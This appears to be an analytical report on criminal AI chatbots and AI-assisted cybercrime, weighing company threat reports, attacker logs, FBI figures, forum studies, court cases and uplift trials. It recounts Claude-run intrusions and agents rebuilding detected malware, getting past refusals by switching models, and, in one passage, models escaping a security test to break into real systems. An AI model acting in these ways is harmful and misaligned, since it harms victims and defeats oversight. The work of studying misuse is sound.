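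Claude researched the targets, set up the phishing, ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group's members designed these automated routines and stepped in mainly to adjust them. They also set up AI agents to rebuild any malware that security products detected. Anthropic warns that attackers could now, "at least in theory", change their malware faster than defenders can respond, but it doesn't give figures for how long the rebuilt versions went undetected.

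In July, Microsoft had described the same group's use of hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and spread malware. This is outside support for the claim that the attacks happened, but the evidence of what Claude did in them comes from Anthropic.

The report's main criminal case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. Some of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Affiliates also stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and published it online to pressure the company to pay.

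Google reported a criminal zero-day in May but did not identify the model involved, so the case is weaker evidence of which tools criminals choose. OpenAI's best-known case that year involved no criminals. Cisco Talos recounts that OpenAI's own models escaped from an authorised security test, for which the developers had relaxed the models' safeguards, and broke into real systems. This is important evidence of what models can do, but not of what criminals buy.

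### What attackers' own logs show

Cisco Talos studied attackers without depending on an AI company, by collecting logs from AI coding tools. These tools often save the user's instructions on the computer where they run, and some attackers had carelessly left the logs behind. The tools included Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Guardrails seldom stopped the attackers for long.

One attacker was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions for that purpose. The model supplied the basic software before it began objecting, and the attacker then had to argue with it over every fix.

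Another attacker secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Up to 582 machines were connected at once, and payments had reached the attacker's account. The attacker used AI extensively on their own servers to repair software and manage logins, but nothing in the recovered conversations linked it to the mining.

The case closest to what chatbot sellers promise involved a Spanish-speaking attacker who targeted small apps inside Telegram. When the first model refused to look for weaknesses, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which quickly did the work. The attacker obtained a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

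This is good evidence that a model without refusals can help in a real attack, but much weaker evidence that attackers use the criminal brands. Talos does not identify the uncensored model or say whether the attacker bought it from a criminal seller or downloaded a free one.

### Why a criminal chatbot might go unnoticed

Branded chatbots are absent from these cases partly because of where investigators looked. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators look for concerning activity on Claude, using their own detection tools, tips from partners and public information. They would probably miss an attack that ran entirely on Grok or a chatbot from Telegram. If a branded chatbot were a wrapper around Claude, Anthropic would receive its requests but might not know which brand sent them.

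The Talos logs could miss chatbots on websites or in Telegram, which may leave fewer records on the attacker's computer than a coding agent does. The method also finds only careless attackers, who may use different tools from careful ones.

Models that run on an attacker's own computer are even harder to trace, because no AI company receives the requests. One company's records could also be misleading. In the Telegram app case, the supplier of the first model would have seen a refusal and then no further requests, and might reasonably have concluded that its guardrails had prevented the attack.

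Stolen accounts can hide attackers even from a company monitoring how its own model is used. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one victim while they attacked other organisations.

A criminal chatbot would probably be hardest to detect in phishing, since the emails seldom show which model wrote them. Someone may well have lost money to an email written by WormGPT or one of its successors, but that would be hard to prove.

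The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 also involved open-weight and mainstream models. The NCSC has a broader view than any one AI company, so the criminal brands probably aren't missing just because AI companies study their own customers.

### Do the reports exaggerate what AI did?

AI companies and security vendors also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, points to the limits of what we can learn from a company's investigation of its own product. A dramatic case can make the company look vigilant and its model look powerful, but it is also embarrassing, so companies could be biased towards either publishing such cases or withholding them.

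Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. About 67% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, the activity that made the major cases so alarming. Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks.

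Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so even this isn't a random sample. It also can't show how popular Claude is with criminals, because everyone in the study used Claude.

Criminals' discussions show a similar pattern. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, with about 373,000 posts and comments in total. Discussion of generative AI had spread widely through the communities where people share knowledge, but had barely reached those concerned with forging documents, exploiting banks and laundering money. However, the study measured only discussion, and people in those communities could use AI without mentioning it.

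The biggest dispute is over how much skill attackers still need. Anthropic argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that individuals now run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. Talos concluded nearly the opposite from its logs, that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them.

The two companies may be describing different people. Anthropic's main cases are successful operations, whereas Talos also found failures, including an AI agent that tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without getting in. Talos could not rule out that the agent's user was an authorised security tester. Anyone who studies mainly successes will tend to overestimate how much AI helps the average attacker.

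Guru and colleagues offer statistical support for Anthropic's side. They scored each account's risk out of 100 and found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. But the score combines the attacker's intentions and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or possible harm, so it doesn't measure uplift.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign of growing danger, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

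On a more modest reading, AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers the September cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic accepts that criminals were stealing and selling data in the same ways before AI, and says the main change is in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. But the ShinyHunters group was already carrying out large thefts, and Anthropic can't show how much of the latest damage AI added because it has no comparable group working without AI.

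### The FBI's figures on AI and fraud

Official crime figures avoid some of these problems because they come from victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 as "AI Related", with reported losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of internet crime complaints to the FBI that year and 4% of the losses.

Sundriyal and colleagues describe these as complaints "involving AI-enabled fraud", but the FBI counts any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint from someone who lost their savings to a fake company that promised to trade shares with AI would qualify, even if the criminals used no AI. The total also includes 763 complaints about harassment or stalking.

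The figures also miss some crimes. The FBI points out that many victims of investment scams don't realise AI may have been involved. Someone who reports a well-written phishing email usually has no reason to mention AI.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Losses in all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
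| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19 million | $929 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10 million | $216 million |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million | $19 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | $32 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. Malware accounts for very little of the losses, although chatbot sellers advertise it heavily. The figure for ransomware is zero, but that may be too low because the FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business and some victims don't report a loss at all.

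The FBI's full breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its rows add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, although each complaint is supposed to have exactly one type. The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show whether such crimes are increasing.

Above all, the label does not identify the AI tool used. It covers cloned voices and fake videos as well as chatbots. Even a victim who correctly suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages cannot tell whether it was ChatGPT, a free model or a subscription bought on Telegram.

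## Who uses criminal chatbots, and do beginners gain from them?

Unlike their victims, criminals know which chatbots they use, and they discuss these tools with one another. Their conversations suggest that beginners are the most interested in criminal chatbots but gain very little from them. Evidence from court cases and experiments with volunteers mostly supports this, at least for chatbots from 2023 to 2025. AI agents may be changing this, but the agents tested are mainstream or open-weight products.

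### What forum users say about criminal chatbots

Hughes and colleagues did the largest study of these conversations, using CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads have nothing to do with AI, because the search terms included "model" and "prompt".

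The researchers closely analysed 3,203 of the threads. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across different topics, and took the other 2,603 because an AI model had labelled them as about programming or hacking with AI. About a fifth of the threads selected by the model were irrelevant. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* makes the analysis sound much larger by describing a study of 100 million posts, which is the size of the whole collection.

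Forum users were very interested in criminal chatbots but seldom described using them for anything. Many asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Others excitedly posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime, usually in very general terms. Users reported that the chatbots could not produce usable code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully to learn or to build working tools.

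They think much of the appeal is social. Newcomers to hacking forums have long bought trivial criminal services or installed Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, partly to feel like hackers. Trying out a criminal chatbot and talking about it serves the same purpose. Many newcomers also want to learn from other people, and some forum users dislike the idea of talking to an AI instead.

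The reviews that Sophos found in 2023 fit this explanation. A forum moderator thought Evil-GPT was inaccurate on criminal questions and no good for complex malware, but might be worth the money "to play around". Someone who tried a demo of XXXGPT found it still refused to write malware, and another user asked whether the product was anything more than a jailbreak. Curiosity could also explain why WormGPT's leaked database lists more than 19,000 people when so few describe any success.

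In a smaller study cited by Hughes and colleagues, Benoît Dupont and two co-authors analysed 160 threads collected by security companies and similarly found very little successful use of criminal chatbots. Most of the discussion was about adopting or jailbreaking mainstream models.

### Why skill still matters

In 2023, Sophos noticed that beginners who wanted malware from a chatbot often got stuck because they couldn't get past the refusals or couldn't understand the errors in the code they got. An uncensored chatbot solves only the first problem.

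Forum users in the larger study gave the same explanation. One pointed out that people who don't understand code can't tell which part has broken, so they struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. Most of the success stories came from people who could already program, and many of those stories were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners had less reason to persist with chatbots because they could get ready-made scripts that worked.

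Experienced hackers have an interest in saying that AI is useless without skill, because their standing on a forum depends partly on their own. But beginners said much the same. When forum users took up Claude in large numbers in January 2026, newcomers often complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it.

That finding comes from an extension of the study to 10 July 2026, which brought the collection to 175,290 threads. For the extension, the researchers read 575 threads, 548 of them picked out by an AI model. Hughes and colleagues had warned that a sample chosen this way is misleading on its own, because it favours long posts about programming with AI. Although such a sample should be good at turning up success stories, it contained many people who had finished a project with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Scams also clearly increased,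 often involving fake offers of access to Claude.

In its 2026 survey of forums, Sophos found members asking one another for help with AI, including basic setup. Offers to hire or partner with AI specialists had also increased since January. Several well-known recruiters who normally look for programmers and con artists were advertising for people good at writing instructions for AI models. They would have little reason to seek out this skill if a chatbot could give anyone the same results.

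Some sellers of malware and scripts worry that AI will take their work, while others tell fellow forum members to rely on their own abilities. The worry suggests that they expect customers to start managing without them, but it doesn't show that they have lost those customers. Hughes and colleagues did find many forum users reporting lower prices for software work and less freelance work, but legitimate programmers were making similar complaints.

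### Where AI caught on

AI has been much more useful for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which depended on automation long before ChatGPT. Spammers fill template websites with AI-written articles and earn money from the adverts. Their income per page has been falling, partly because Google now answers many searches with its own AI summaries, so they use AI to produce more pages. Other people sell AI-written e-books. Hughes and colleagues found that such schemes often made only a few hundred dollars a week.

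Romance scammers use AI either to talk to more people at once or to make a few conversations more convincing, sometimes with a cloned voice. But they complain that some potential victims are turning to chatbots for company and that the rest have become more suspicious. One forum user guessed that if 5,000 members copied a scheme based on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. Romance scams and influencer schemes are probably easier for a beginner to start than hacking, but that also makes them crowded.

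The researchers' paper describes programmers saving time and spammers working on a larger scale, so the press statement from Edinburgh goes too far when it quotes them as saying that AI is "not delivering them real benefits in their own work". Daniel Thomas, a co-author, was more accurate when he said in a University of Strathclyde statement that the experiments were "not yet translating into widespread, step-change capability".

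Members of the fraud communities on Dread talk about AI unevenly. Sundriyal and colleagues searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions, and found at least one in only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%. The table, calculated from their figures, follows the typical order of a fraud.

| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
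|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Exploiting banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Cashing out and laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The communities for the last two stages, banking and laundering, are quiet, which only partly explains why they had so few mentions of AI. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the card, technique and identity communities did, there would have been about 25 mentions instead of eight. The first mention in the banking community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came 27 months after it.

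Sundriyal and colleagues also count forged identities among the late stages that AI has barely affected. Their figures don't support this, since AI's share of the discussion there is as high as in the communities for fraud techniques. One would expect AI to appear there, because fake documents and faces are an obvious use for image generators.

WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names came up 109 times. The researchers take this as evidence that criminal chatbots have "a measurable presence", but that is only about three mentions a month since ChatGPT's release. The search would have missed some discussion of AI in general, because its 32 search expressions did not include DeepSeek or the word "AI" on its own.

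### Guardrails slow people down

Hughes and colleagues found that guardrails help, which surprised them a little because they are critical of the AI industry. In 2023 forum users could jailbreak mainstream models fairly easily. From late 2024 users complained that effective jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. By 2026 jailbreaks had become much more elaborate.

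Almost anyone determined enough can still get past a model's guardrails, but a criminal who has to find a new method every week can't easily build a large automated business that way. Hughes and colleagues compare this to closing down criminal websites, which soon reappear, but only after their owners have lost time and money. They also point to people who charged for sexualised fake images of real women in 2023. Customers would have had little reason to pay if every mainstream image generator had made such pictures on request.

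Guardrails probably hinder beginners most. A skilled programmer can use AI for ordinary code, which is seldom refused, and write the harmful part themselves. The attackers whose logs Cisco Talos recovered were seldom delayed for long, whereas the beginners Sophos observed in 2023 often gave up at the first obstacle.

This protection depends on the best available models having guardrails. Forum users already considered DeepSeek less strict than its American rivals, and the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no requests when the British government tested it in late 2026. Some forum users preferred models with guardrails because the alternatives were slower and worse, but that reason will weaken as open-weight models improve.

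### What the forums could miss

Open forums reveal little about the more professional groups, which meet in private. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on organised crime, but a smaller one in the evidence on beginners, since private groups have little reason to let them in.

People who succeed may keep quiet about it, and this is harder to rule out. On the forum Dread, 8.8% of users write nearly half of the content. The typical user outside that core has posted twice and was active for less than a day, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. A beginner could ask one question, leave and succeed, and a study of the forum would not detect it.

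Hughes and colleagues reply, as they do about malware, that if the methods worked, there would be a visible market for them, or at least some guides. Forum users share methods for AI-written spam, but not for running criminal businesses automatically.

This is a good argument, but the researchers' own evidence weakens it. When forum users asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, so no market developed even though the technology worked. Discussion of automated articles also declined steadily after an early peak, and the researchers think this was because people had learned how to produce them. Interest in criminal chatbots could in principle have fallen for the same reason, but there was no earlier period in which users reported success with them.

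Their reply is most convincing for services that mainstream models refuse to provide. A service that reliably helped beginners produce working ransomware would be worth a lot of money, and its owner would have to advertise somewhere to reach them.

### Prosecuted cases in Japan

Japanese police have made several arrests that seem to support the sellers' claims. The closest match is Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki who used free AI tools to make a ransomware-like program in March 2023. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he wanted to "earn easy money". Asia News Network's *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* reports that he told police he had thought he could do anything if he asked AI.

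*Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* (Protos) reports that Hayashi was unemployed when he wrote the code and said it took him less than six hours. A Tokyo court gave him a suspended three-year sentence in October 2024. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) cites a report that he was the first person in Japan to be convicted of a crime involving generative AI. But the police knew of no damage from the program, and the case doesn't show that Hayashi could have broken into a company and made it pay.

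The cases that did cause damage involved teenagers with more experience. In February 2025 The Japan Times (2025) reported the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 who had used a program to sign up for Rakuten Mobile phone lines in other people's names. The 16-year-old led the programming, with help from ChatGPT. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) adds that they had bought more than 3 billion login details and were suspected of earning cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (about $50,000) by reselling the lines. The stolen logins, the most important part of the scheme, came from someone they knew through Telegram.

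Later that year, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over the theft of about 7.25 million customer records from the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he made the program with ChatGPT and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun. A second suspect, 18, had taught himself to program from about the third grade and had once come third in a cybersecurity contest, according to Adnkronos' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

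Someone had shared the program in a group chat, and the authorities thought that a boy then in the sixth grade might also have been involved. If he was, he is the best example here of a beginner taking part in a serious attack, but he would have used a finished program from someone else, as beginners did before AI.

The most recent case is similar. In November 2025 a boy in his last year of junior high school cancelled 46,812 customers' accounts on the streaming service Bandai Channel. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he had been programming since about the fourth grade and found the vulnerability himself by studying the service's data traffic. Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the original code and turned to ChatGPT because the code ran too slowly. ChatGPT helped him finish the program in another programming language.

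The boys and Hayashi used ChatGPT and other free services, so they didn't need a criminal chatbot. A handful of arrests can't show how common such cases are, especially since police mostly catch careless people and newspapers favor stories about schoolboys and ChatGPT.

### Trials with beginners

Trials avoid that problem by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant one, and the research organisation RAND carried it out for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of a series of tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

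AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical people were 1.4 times faster.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 40 people, and the margin of error on the 18-point gap would be about 20 points either way. The true benefit could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 40 points.

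AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. The researchers think it gave them some basic knowledge, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Refusals also hindered people with AI. Half met at least one, and 40% of those (one in five of everyone with AI) had to follow up three or more times.

A contest run by the training company Hack The Box seems to show the opposite pattern. It gave 958 human teams and 120 teams with AI agents 72 hours to solve 36 security challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams chose whether to use AI, so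 those that did may have differed in other ways.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the benefit of AI depends on how hard the task is. Novices would gain more on easy attacks, where a technical person may not need help. Experts would gain more on hard attacks because they know how to use what the AI provides, while novices fail even with its help. Either way, a beginner with a 2025 chatbot was still far from being a capable attacker.

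Two studies bear on whether AI teaches beginners anything, as FraudGPT's seller promised it would. The participants in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) got better at recognising network intrusions with a language model's help and felt they had learned a lot, though this was defensive work. In *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026), Kearns, Jones and colleagues studied six years of data from a Carnegie Mellon University security contest and found that the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge had fallen to five minutes in 2026. They concluded that students could now get the right answer without building the skill. A criminal may not need the skill unless something goes wrong that the AI can't fix.

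### AI agents could change the answer

With chatbots, beginners had to run the code and understand the errors themselves. An AI agent does both, so it removes the second of the two obstacles Sophos described.

RAND's researchers gave the challenges from their earlier trial to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every challenge in less than an hour, including the ones that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial, at a total cost of under $20. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

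The researchers conclude that novices may soon be able to exploit many systems that lack the latest fixes, if they can't already. This is the strongest evidence that the earlier findings are out of date, but it isn't a second trial, because the researchers ran the agents themselves and no novices took part. Nobody was defending the targets, and in one case a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the system. A criminal would also have to choose a victim, avoid getting caught and find a way to make money.

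A trial from November 2026 gives a better idea of how much the person still matters. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model that the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused such work.

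| | With AI | Without AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of security flaws and other findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was much larger than in the RAND trial, but these participants were not beginners, and the highest scorer, with 158, worked without AI.

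The last column may be the best guide to what a beginner could do. Someone who knows nothing about hacking can do little more than start the agent, so their result should resemble the agent's own. In this test the agent found more than the average person with AI did, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues found that people often got further by telling the agent which target to try next or which method to use. However, the agent's result comes from only one run, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over an undefended test network without such help.

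The forum data end in July 2026, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noticed from September. Those attackers used tools that beginners could also get. It will be hard to find out how many of them were beginners, because an agent's commands can look the same whether a beginner or an expert started it.
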